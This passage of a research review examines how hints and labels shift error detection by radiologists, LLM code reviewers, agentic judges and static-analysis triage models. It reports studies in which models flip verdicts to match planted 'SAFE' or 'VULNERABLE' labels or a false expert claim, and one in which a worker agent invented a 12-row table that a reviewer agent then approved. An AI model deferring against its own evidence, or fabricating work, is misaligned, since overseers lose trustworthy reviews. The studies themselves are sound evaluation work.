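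The marks did affect what people decided about the spots they clicked on. Across the experiments in *Suspicious minds*, people who clicked on a harmless spot reported it 68% of the time when a mark appeared and 3% of the time when none did. In the earlier safety-net experiment, where the software displayed every mark, people accepted 14% of the false ones. The difference between 68% and 14% is probably due in part to people clicking on spots that already look suspicious to them. But in *Suspicious minds*, the mark is almost entirely a judgment on something the person has already examined.

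### Messages that give no location

In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), a message beside the mammogram indicated whether the software had found a cancer, but nothing on the image showed where. Each of the 152 participants took part in one of four experiments and read 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software was right on 67% of the images with a cancer and 67% of those without one.

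| People | Message for a suspected cancer | Message for other images |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, people missed more cancers when the software had failed to flag the image, and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a healthy one. In the four experiments, people reported a cancer on 15.5–16.9% of images. Since only 10% contained a cancer, they must have raised a false alarm on at least 6–8% of the healthy images.

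The messages mainly changed how much evidence people demanded. This shift in criterion was the largest effect in the study, while d′ did not differ reliably overall between flagged and unflagged images. Some shift was reasonable, because a flagged image had an 18% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 5% for an unflagged one.

The difference in misses between flagged and unflagged images was larger when every image had a message, and larger with "present" than with "likely". People also missed more cancers overall when every image had a message. "Cancer Absent" seems to have reassured them more than the lack of a message did. The wording and frequency of the messages did not reliably affect false alarms. The version with the fewest misses displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest.

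People who saw "Cancer Likely" only on flagged images missed more cancers with the message than without it. This result does not fit the others, and Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for it.

They call the difference between flagged and unflagged images over-reliance, but anyone who used the messages at all would show this difference. As in the warning experiments, no comparison group worked without hints.

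The experiments show that a hint can change people's errors without directing their eyes anywhere. The messages could not draw attention to one part of the breast over another, so they must have changed how much evidence people required or how thoroughly they searched the whole image. Some of the errors in experiments with boxes may have the same cause. If so, making the boxes less conspicuous would not prevent them.

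*Suspicious minds* recorded people's gaze when they were given a similar hint. In its second experiment, 43 people searched images with and without a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the image was to contain a cluster. They could click to reveal marks in both conditions. With the score, they spent about 1.9 seconds longer per image, and they added more time when the score was higher. False alarms also rose with the score, by more than a third on images scored above 7. Coverage rose from 65.5% to 68.0% and the detection rate from 64% to 67%, but neither change was statistically reliable. A verdict hint can therefore make people search for longer, but the extra time did not clearly help them find more.

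### Do trained readers respond in the same way?

Verdict hints can have a large effect on radiologists. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. They used BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

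Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI marks, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. This contrast might arise because an expert can check a marked vessel directly, whereas a category for a whole mammogram gives them nothing specific to check, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Results from untrained volunteers may therefore exaggerate how much experts follow wrong marks, but are less likely to exaggerate how much they follow wrong verdicts.

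Readers' own accounts suggest that hints affect both what they examine and how they judge it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists saw an AI's output after their own reading. When they changed a rating, about a third of their reasons were that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, about a third were that they trusted it more than themselves, and the rest were other or unclear. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason.

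*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides gaze data for the ten British screening readers mentioned earlier who, when using AI, found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. On those cases, the readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This change is small compared with the drop in detection, and the pause rate does not show whether the readers looked at the cancers.

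The same readers also raised fewer false alarms on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, with the median rate falling from 79% to 61%. Readers who require stronger evidence before reporting a cancer will raise fewer false alarms but also detect fewer cancers. If the readers had become equally strict on the cancers that the AI missed, their detection rate would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. It actually fell to 39%. The additional drop could reflect a poorer search, but there were only 14 cases of each kind, and every reader did the session without AI first.

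## Code reviewers told that a scan found a problem

The volunteers who saw "Cancer Present" beside a mammogram mostly changed how much evidence they required before reporting a cancer. AI code reviewers receive similar messages. PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, for example, put a pull request's title and description into the same prompt as the code, and many reviewers also receive the result of an automated scan.

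Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested how much such text matters. They gave eight language models identical code and varied only the sentence above it. The code came from PrimeVul, a collection of real security flaws in C and C++ programs. They used 435 vulnerable functions and the benign version of each, in which developers had fixed the flaw. A fix may change only a line or two, so a reviewer that reacts to risky-looking code in general will treat both versions alike.

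| Condition | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard anchor | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked the code VULNERABLE |
| Soft anchor | The code passed the pre-merge security checks | The code did not pass them |
| Consequence framing | Recognising safe code avoids needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
| Task framing | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |

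The anchors are hints about the verdict. The framings describe only the consequences of a mistake or the job to do, and give no information about the particular function. In another condition, the models read that a principal security engineer had written the code, or that a newly hired junior developer had. Under a neutral prompt, the models had only to judge whether the code was safe or vulnerable.

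Every function appeared with both labels, so the labels did not help distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones, but the models had no information that would reveal this.

### Hits and false alarms moved together

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 61% of the vulnerable functions when told that a scan had marked the code SAFE and 89% when told that it had marked the code VULNERABLE, a gain of 28 percentage points. But its false alarms on the fixed functions rose by 32 points, from 51% to 84%. GPT 5.2 flagged fewer vulnerable functions and fewer fixed ones when told that the scan had found a problem.

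The full rates make it possible to work out sensitivity and criterion. For Claude with the VULNERABLE label:

d′ = z(0.892) − z(0.837) = 1.24 − 0.98 = 0.26

c = −½ (1.24 + 0.98) = −1.11

The same calculation for three of the models gives:

| Model and label | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SAFE | 61.2% | 51.3% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, neutral prompt | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
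| Claude Sonnet 4.6, VULNERABLE | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| GPT 5.2, SAFE | 90.3% | 88.5% | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| GPT 5.2, neutral prompt | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| GPT 5.2, VULNERABLE | 81.1% | 77.7% | 0.12 | −0.82 |
| LLaMA 3.3, SAFE | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.16 | +0.66 |
| LLaMA 3.3, neutral prompt | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3, VULNERABLE | 69.2% | 67.6% | 0.05 | −0.48 |

The label made Claude much more likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling which version of a function was vulnerable. Its criterion moved by almost a full unit between the two labels, while its d′ changed by no more than 0.02. With 435 functions of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so the small differences in the d′ column mean little.

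The pattern holds beyond these three models. Shahriar and colleagues compared the change in hits with the change in false alarms for 48 combinations of model and condition. On average, each one-point rise in hits came with a 0.99-point rise in false alarms, and the correlation between the two changes was 0.97. Hits rose more than false alarms in only 14 combinations, none of which involved a commercial model, and the difference was at most 3.6 points.

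GPT's reversal came almost entirely from the VULNERABLE label, since the SAFE label changed its hit rate by only a quarter of a point. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that explicitly calling the code vulnerable makes the model suspicious of the label. Mistral Small 3 also moved against the hard anchor but followed the soft one. The researchers have no explanation for why some models react in reverse.

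Softer wording mainly weakened the reassuring anchor. In five models that followed the anchors, the explicit SAFE label changed the hit rate by 11 points on average, while "passed" changed it by only four. The alarming versions each changed it by about eight points. "Did not pass" does not contain "vulnerable", so the models were not merely repeating a word from the prompt.

Framing had the largest effect, and all eight models responded in the expected direction. The sentence about avoiding delays lowered hits by 25 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, while the sentence about breaches hardly changed them. Asking for violations raised hits by 16 points, and asking the model to verify compliance lowered them by about four. The sentence about delays affected LLaMA 3.3 the most, lowering its hits from 52% to 11% and its false alarms from 49% to 7%.

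Shahriar and colleagues describe the two sentences about consequences as logically equivalent, but one mentions only the harm from a false alarm and the other only the harm from a miss. A reviewer told that false alarms are harmful should demand more evidence, so some shift was appropriate. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the two task framings ask for different work.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that the requested output can also shift a model's criterion for calling code defective. Models asked to explain and fix code tended to treat it as defective even when it was correct. They did this less when the prompt dropped the request for a fix and separated reading the requirements from auditing the code.

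### Reviewers with little discrimination to lose

Given a vulnerable function and its fixed version, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.26 would find the vulnerable one more suspicious only 57% of the time. For LLaMA 3.3, the figure is between 51% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This weakens the evidence from hits and false alarms moving together. A reviewer that cannot tell two versions apart has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate at every criterion, so the two must change together. Even if the SAFE label had made these models read the code carelessly, d′ could not have fallen much.

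The lack of improvement is more informative. If a warning had prompted a careful and successful check, hits should have risen by clearly more than false alarms. But a model could look closely at the risky operation in both versions, fail to understand that the fix makes one of them safe, and flag both. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) points out that a vulnerable function in PrimeVul may also have flaws that its developers didn't fix. Reporting one of those in the fixed version would count as a false alarm.

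Low sensitivity also makes it sensible to follow the scan. Suppose half of all functions are vulnerable and a scan is right 70% of the time, so a function it flags has a 70% chance of being vulnerable. The criterion that gives the fewest errors on flagged functions is then:

c = ln(0.3 / 0.7) / d′ = −0.85 / 0.26 = −3.3

A reviewer with that criterion would flag more than 99% of the functions the scan had flagged. Claude gave the label far less weight, with a criterion of −1.11.

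Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the models were biased rather than using the context sensibly. They argue that false alarms should not rise, because closer inspection of benign code would find nothing, and that detections of real flaws should not fall, because reassurance does not remove a flaw. But a reviewer that had little evidence of its own and treated the scan as evidence would also show both changes. The results are better evidence that the label did not lead to a useful check than that the models gave it too much weight.

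### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Shahriar and colleagues also checked which flaws the models reported. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe both under the neutral prompt and when told that a junior developer had written them, but called them vulnerable when told that a principal security engineer had. (GPT reacted to this hint, too, in the opposite direction from what one would expect.) It named the actual flaw in two of the nine functions, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five.

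One function assumed that a list of attribute names contained no duplicates, and a file with duplicate names would crash the program. GPT first found no obvious problem. With the expert as author, it flagged the function but wrongly reported a dangling pointer, a reference to memory that is no longer valid. A study that counted only verdicts would score all nine changes as successful detections.

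Nine cases from one model are a small sample, and they come from the author condition, not the scan condition. Shahriar and colleagues say they saw the same behaviour in every model but give counts only for these nine cases. They also don't compare them with the flaws GPT named when it flagged code under the neutral prompt. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found that language models often reach correct verdicts about vulnerabilities through faulty reasoning, so five wrong explanations out of nine might not be unusual.

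The answer format further limits this evidence. The models had to reply with only a short structured record, with an explanation of at most ten words. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have constrained the models' reasoning. The record also put the verdict before the location and explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so unless it reasoned privately first, it wrote the verdict before working out the explanation. A wrong explanation may therefore be a quick justification of the verdict, and it is weak evidence of how the model processed the code.

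More reasoning does not automatically help a model tell vulnerable code from fixed code. In Liu and Gao's experiments, models wrote out their analysis of PrimeVul functions step by step. Without hints, DeepSeek's chat model found 45% of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 27% of the fixed ones. A DeepSeek model with extra reasoning found 78% of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 60% of the fixed ones. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.5 for both models, so the one with extra reasoning differed mostly in having a lower criterion for flagging code.

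### Why subtle flaws are more affected

The hints had more effect on flaws that require reasoning than on flaws with a recognisable appearance. Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common kinds of flaw into these two groups. Recognisable flaws include a write that can run past the end of a buffer. Flaws that require reasoning, such as a division by a number that could be zero in rare circumstances, make the reviewer follow values or the state of the program. The hit rate changed between the SAFE and VULNERABLE labels by an average of 20 points for flaws that require reasoning and 13 points for recognisable ones. With the soft anchors, the changes were 14 and 8 points.

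They suggest that subtle flaws leave a model close to its decision boundary, where a little outside pressure can change the verdict. Signal detection theory also predicts a larger effect on flaws that are harder to detect. Under the neutral prompt, four of the models found an average of 91% of the recognisable flaws and 79% of those that require reasoning. If the threshold for reporting a flaw dropped by 0.4 for both types, the hit rate would rise by about 5 percentage points for recognisable flaws and 10 for those that require reasoning. When Shahriar and colleagues asked for violations of the guidelines, the rates rose by 4 and 11 points, respectively.

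The theory can also explain an apparent exception. The sentence about avoiding delays lowered hits by 27 points for recognisable flaws and by a similar 30 points for the others. Raising the threshold by 0.9 would lower them by about 24 and 33 points, because a large enough shift makes a reviewer miss obvious flaws too.

The same shift in criterion in every group is therefore enough to produce most of the difference between them. However, a hint that made a model reason less would also reduce detection most for flaws that require reasoning. Distinguishing these explanations would take false-alarm rates for each kind of flaw, but the analysis by kind covers only hit rates.

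### Does a changed verdict mean an unchanged examination?

If the label changed the verdict without improving discrimination, the models may have examined the code exactly as before. One result that supports this is that models that trusted the senior engineer more than the junior developer almost never caught a flaw with the senior label that they missed with the junior label. If the evidence from each function stays the same and only the threshold for reporting a flaw rises, the model will lose some detections but gain none. A change in what the model examined could easily have produced both gains and losses.

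But the inference is not safe, even apart from the low sensitivity. The label came before the code in the prompt, so it could have influenced how the model represented every line. A warning could also have made a model search until it found something to report, which would raise both hits and false alarms. A single-turn answer contains no record of a search, so it can't confirm or rule this out.

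A model's internal states may also hold more information about whether code is correct than its verdict does. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers could tell correct programs from incorrect ones more accurately from a model's internal states than from its own confidence. A label might change those states without a visible effect on d′, or it might leave them intact and change only how the model uses them, and researchers cannot tell which from the verdicts alone.

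The neutral prompt is also an imperfect baseline. Claude found 73% of the vulnerable functions with the neutral prompt, 83% when the senior engineer was the author, and 82% when it was the junior developer. Mentioning an author raised the rate by about ten points, almost regardless of who the author was. *Represented but misread* found a similar effect in another task, where the mere presence of a sentence about the base rate moved the criterion by 0.42 on average. The comparison between SAFE and VULNERABLE avoids this problem because both prompts mention a scan. But measuring how much of the effect comes from each verdict would require a baseline prompt that mentions a scan without giving its result.

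### Claims that a model can check

A label alone gives the reviewer nothing specific to verify. Liu and Gao tested more detailed notes about individual operations in the code, which also partly showed the reviewer where to look. They gave the model some notes falsely describing a vulnerable function as having the safety check it lacked, and others falsely describing a fixed function as missing a check. For comparison, they used true notes about the same operations.

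DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. But false warnings raised the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. If hints only changed the model's criterion, false warnings should have lowered that share. The model's answers disputed 80% of the false warnings and only 28% of the false assurances.

Liu and Gao's explanation is that a claim that a check is missing leads the model to look for it, while a claim that the check is present gives the model a reason to move on. When they asked the same model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. So the model could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check, although some false assurances may also have been harder to refute. They repeated the main comparison on seven other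 models, and in six of them false assurances again pulled verdicts towards their claims more than false warnings did.

These results are evidence that some hints change what a reviewer examines, which qualifies Shahriar and colleagues' conclusion that context mainly changes a model's willingness to flag code. The effect depends on the details of the note and on whether the reviewer can easily check them. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reports that code reviewers given structured evidence that nobody had checked caught more defects but also rejected more sound changes, the pattern expected from a greater willingness to flag code.

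Scepticism towards warnings can also lead reviewers to dismiss real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested language models on 200 warnings about Android driver code, 40 of which concerned confirmed bugs. When asked to filter out the false alarms, the models also dismissed between 11 and 18 of the real bugs.

### Reviewers with tools

Shahriar and colleagues tested models from between late 2024 and early 2026, which each gave one answer without running anything. Newer reviewers are often agents. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), for example, tests agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and scores the findings they report. An agent could run the code and discover that the scan was wrong.

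*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects a reviewer from a false verdict. Four models judged whether another agent had completed its task. They could read the agent's full record, run code and inspect the files or database the agent had worked on. About half of the tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. Each model judged the work first without a hint, then again after reading that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

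| Model | Correct verdicts overturned, all tasks | Correct verdicts overturned, SWE-Bench Verified | Wrong verdicts corrected, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 37% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 12% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 36% | 42% |

Models with tools still sometimes changed their verdicts in response to the hint, and the newer Claude model did so more often than the older one. Sonnet's 3% may understate its susceptibility, because Sonnet had produced the fixes in that set and may have favoured its own work. All four models changed wrong verdicts more often than correct ones, which fits the idea that a hint has the most effect when the reviewer's own evidence is weak.

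Agents leave a log, so Brown and colleagues could compare what a model did with and without the hint. They asked a panel of three language models to classify each case in which the hint had overturned a correct verdict. The panel judged that in 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's, the model had investigated much as it did without the hint and reached the correct conclusion, then deferred to the expert. In one case, a model confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a database but still marked the work as failing.

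In other cases, the hint shortened the investigation. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had invented a table of 12. Without a hint, the reviewer made 30 tool calls and discovered the invented table. When told the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls and scored the work 95 out of 100. These shorter searches accounted for 11% of the harmful changes in the two Claude models and 23% across all four models.

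A hint could also improve the search. About a third of the corrected verdicts followed a decisive check that the model had skipped the first time. For example, one reviewer could not open a web page and assumed a claim about it was true. After reading that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

The percentages are approximate because the panel knew the right answer and had to put every harmful change into one of three categories. Opus 4.7 was also on the panel that classified its own errors. Still, the logs provide more direct evidence than single-turn verdicts. A false verdict usually changed these agents' conclusions without changing their investigations much, though in a minority of cases it shortened or redirected the search.

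The wording of the hint also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed piece of work contained. When told that an expert had found every kind on the list, it marked 65% of those it had previously left unmarked. When told that the expert's findings should be verified, it marked 22%. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet abandoned from 18% to 5%, but also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected after the hint from 30% to 12%.

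## Language models told where the error is

One of the earlier tests of what language models can do with the location of an error used chains of reasoning instead of code. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find the first mistake in a worked solution and whether they could produce a better solution once told where the mistake was.

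PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of problem: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing nested brackets in the right sequence. People marked the first mistake in each solution, except for the bracket problems, where a program did most of the marking. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed with each other almost perfectly.

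The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, gave the exact location of the mistake (or correctly reported none) for 40% of the solutions when given the whole solution at once, and for 53% when judging one step at a time. Judging step by step also made models more likely to report a mistake in a sound solution. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question gives the model another chance to report a mistake. For example, a model that wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps would flag at least one step in 46% of sound 12-step solutions.

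### Retrying from the mistake

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues used a procedure they call backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution, choosing the likeliest token each time.
2. The experimenters look up the step that contains the first mistake.
3. They remove that step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 writes the step again, this time with some randomness.
4. Because the new step is often identical to the old one, PaLM 2 produces up to eight versions and the experimenters look for one that differs.
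5. PaLM 2 continues from the new step to a final answer, again without randomness.

As a control, they also backtracked from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers put right: true location | Wrong answers put right: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
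| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of the error helped in every task, though most wrong answers stayed wrong. In four of the five tasks, a random location helped roughly half as much. Some of that help comes from luck, since a random step in a five-step solution is often the faulty one. A step before the mistake can also help, because PaLM 2 then rewrites the faulty step too. A random location helped least on the bracket solutions, which averaged about 25 steps.

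Tyen and colleagues also simulated a locator that sometimes pointed to the wrong step. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. Whether backtracking helps also depends on the model's initial accuracy. By their calculation for the shuffled-objects task, backtracking from true error locations would raise accuracy from 50% to 69%, but would lower it from 99% to 93%.

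These gains provide little evidence about what a model examines, because PaLM 2 never received the mistake's location. Its prompt did not mention a mistake and no longer contained the faulty step. The experimenters used the location to decide where the model should try again. The result therefore shows that the location is useful to whoever controls the retry, but not that a model reads a step more carefully when someone points to it.

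The low scores for finding mistakes date from 2023. Three years later, Liu and Gao had a DeepSeek chat model predict the output of short programs step by step, and found no errors in the 337 claims they checked about the programs' structure, such as which branch a program takes. When the same model audited real code for vulnerabilities, its statements about individual lines were almost always correct, and its errors were omissions and misjudgements. Checking an elementary step is therefore no longer the obvious weak point, although this test covered the model's own reasoning, not mistakes made by someone else.

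### When the model has the right answer

Knowing the correct solution is different from knowing where a faulty one goes wrong. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions, using one set of 1,002 attempts at primary-school word problems and another of 2,077 solutions to harder problems. They gave the models the problem and the faulty solution either alone, with a correct reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's own solution. The model wrote this corrected version itself by adapting the reference to the student's method.

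| Correct first step found (school problems / harder problems) | No reference | Reference solution | Corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% / 39% | 64% / 44% | 65% / 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% / 24% | 62% / 40% | 65% / 48% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% / 43% | 64% / 50% | 64% / 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 45% / 22% | 30% / 29% | 19% / 21% |

Random guessing would find 18% of the errors in the first set and 10% in the second. The reference helped most models, but even with it they missed more than a third of the errors in school arithmetic. Comparison is difficult partly because two solutions can differ without either being wrong. In one example, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown, while the reference took three steps without one, so the two could not be compared line by line. The corrected version removes much of this mismatch.

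Srivatsa and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was how closely the reference matched the student's work up to the error. Whether the model could solve the problem itself hardly mattered. The Qwen model, which its developers had tuned for mathematics, shows that a model can be good at solving problems yet fail to correct a student's mistake. Its "corrected" solutions often kept the mistake and then added further false steps to reach the right final answer.

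Every solution in these sets contained an error, so the models only had to say where it was. The experiment therefore tests locating an error separately from detecting one, but it gives no false-alarm rate. The results also suggest that a location hint could help, because the 2024-era models tested often failed to locate the error even when given the correct solution.

### Judging static-analysis alerts

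Static-analysis tools inspect code without running it and produce alerts, which typically give a line and a suspected defect, such as a write past the end of an array. An alert is therefore both a location hint and a weak verdict hint. Many alerts are false, and developers increasingly use language models to sort them.

*Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-sized reasoning models on alerts from three collections of test programs, Juliet, FormAI and SV-COMP. The model could request missing information, such as the definition of a data structure, and a program would supply it. To reduce mistakes, the researchers ran the model several times on each alert and checked whether its verdicts agreed. For FormAI, they added a step in which the model compared the reasoning from the different runs and chose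 a verdict.

With these measures, the models kept at least 98% of the real bugs in every collection and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms. Those rates imply a d′ of at least 3.7, whereas the reviewers that Shahriar and colleagues tested on vulnerable and fixed functions performed close to chance.

Some of the Juliet test cases were probably in the models' training data. One model, o4-mini, could often identify the original case even after the researchers had removed the identifying details. Klieber and colleagues therefore rely mainly on FormAI, where they compared the models' answers with their own unpublished judgements. In a few cases the model's explanation persuaded them that their initial judgement had been wrong. Changing those labels may well have made them more accurate, but reconsidering only the labels that differ from a model's answers also tends to raise its score.

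Stronger evidence came from asking the model to write a program that would trigger the suspected bug. A separate check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so a program that passed was good evidence of a real bug.

Results are much less favourable for warnings about operating-system code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* tests GPT-5.5 on Android driver warnings in several setups. One uses Codex, a coding agent that could search the whole kernel source. Another uses BugLens, a system built for filtering warnings. In a third, Evident, the model only prepares a small test program around the suspicious code, and a conventional analyser decides whether the error can occur.

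| Arrangement | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 1.3 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 2.6 |

The cautionary instruction prevented seven real bugs from being dismissed and added one false alarm. That looks better than a change of criterion alone would produce, but with only 40 bugs the difference in d′ could be chance. Evident dismissed no real bugs, though it left more false alarms for people to check.

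One bug in this set shows how a correct location can still mislead. An audio driver accepts a number from the user, rejects it if it is above 16, and then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-entry array. The alert pointed to the write, and the check just above it appears to make the write safe. But the number is a signed 64-bit integer, which the nearby code does not show. A very large negative number passes the check and can become 17 when the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable, so the loop writes past the end of the array. Both an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers had overlooked this bug.

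The kind of code probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of Klieber and colleagues, since driver functions depend heavily on code elsewhere in the kernel. The models and the defects also differed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation across four newly labelled sets of warnings. It scored models by F1, which combines the share of false alarms a model identifies with the share of its dismissals that are correct. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets, and combining answers from repeated runs usually did not help. By contrast, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that methods combining language models with static analysis removed 94–98% of false alarms at the technology company Tencent while keeping most real bugs.

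These studies all measure how well a model judges code that a tool has already flagged. Bugs that the tool didn't flag don't count toward the score. None of the studies compares the same model on the same code with and without the flagged location, so they can't show what difference the location made.

### Which parts of a bug report drive a repair

A user's bug report is a less precise hint. It may contain a description of the failure, the steps that cause it, the expected behaviour, the software version and a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) used 319 real bugs in Python and Java projects to measure which of these parts affect the repair a model writes, in *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*.

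The model first writes a repair from the full report, then writes new repairs with different combinations of sections hidden, always without randomness. The researchers measure how far each new repair differs from the first one and use these differences to calculate a Shapley value for each section. This value is the average change from hiding that section, taken over the different combinations of other sections that might already be hidden.

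Suppose a report has only a description and a version number. Hiding the description changes the repair by 40 points, hiding the version changes it by 10, and hiding both changes it by 60. The values are then:

description = ½ [40 + (60 − 10)] = 45

version = ½ [10 + (60 − 40)] = 15

Ehsani and colleagues convert the values to shares, here 75% and 25%, and call them "attention". The shares measure influence on the output and have no direct connection with the attention weights inside a transformer.

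In all three models, the description had a larger share in successful repairs than in failed ones, and the version information had a smaller share. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers also hid individual sentences and pieces of code. Several pieces affected the repair in 117 reports, the influence was concentrated on one piece in 138, and hiding any single piece changed nothing in 64. Repairs succeeded more often when the influence was spread out, and also when the model depended on the stack trace, the part most like a location hint.

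In one failure, the model based its repair mostly on a sentence about an external code change that it could not open. The repair needed to handle a type of error described earlier in the report, but it did not.

Hiding text is an intervention, so the results are good evidence that these parts affected the repair. The link with success is only a correlation. A vague description, for instance, could both have less influence on the model and make the bug harder to fix. The shares in each report also add up to 100%, so a large share for the version number may only mean that the model made little use of anything else.

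Every prompt also gave the models the bug's location by including the function that contained it. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 65% of the bugs, GPT-OSS-20B 52% and Qwen3-32B 41%, so being given the right function often wasn't enough. These figures can't show how much the location helped, because no condition withheld the function.

### What a correct location proves

If a reviewer finds more faults when someone marks them, the mark may have led it to analyse the marked code more deeply. But the mark may also have left it fewer places to search, or revealed that there was an error to find.

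Shortening the search can be very useful even when the reviewer's judgement is poor. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 open-source projects with conventional tools that pick out suspicious functions, such as those missing a check recently added to a similar function. A small language model then ranked the candidates, and stronger AI agents and people checked the ones they read. The small model could hardly tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version (AUC 0.56, or a d′ of about 0.2), but the project still found 187 confirmed memory-safety flaws.

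De Wachter and colleagues tested the search on 75 publicly known vulnerabilities, and the affected function ranked among the top 25 candidates for its project in only 21% of cases. The conventional tools were the main limit on coverage, because the model never received a function they had not flagged.

Liu and Gao's experiment comes closer to separating the explanations. Besides the false notes described earlier, they tested true notes about the operations that the fix affected, true notes raising concerns about other operations, and no notes. Notes about the affected operations raised accuracy by six percentage points in one DeepSeek model and four in another, though the six-point gain was not statistically reliable. With these notes, the second model cleared more of the fixed functions and found a slightly smaller share of the vulnerable ones, so the notes did not simply make it flag more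 functions. Because the notes also contained facts about the code, even a clear gain could not be credited to location alone.

Notes about other places changed accuracy by no more than one point. In the vulnerable functions, these notes in effect marked harmless code and left the fault unmarked, so the result is some evidence that misplaced marks do not distract these models much. But the accuracy figure combines vulnerable and fixed functions, so a loss on one could cancel a gain on the other. The functions were also at most 150 lines long, which left the models little to search.

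A small pilot by the same researchers gave a contrary result. Without notes, the model classified both versions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs of functions. With notes, it got 11 pairs right, but with the same notes written as a checklist, it got only five or six. After working through the checklist, it labeled more functions safe. It may have stopped reviewing at the end of the list, much as people stop searching once they have checked the marks, or it may only have become more likely to label code safe.

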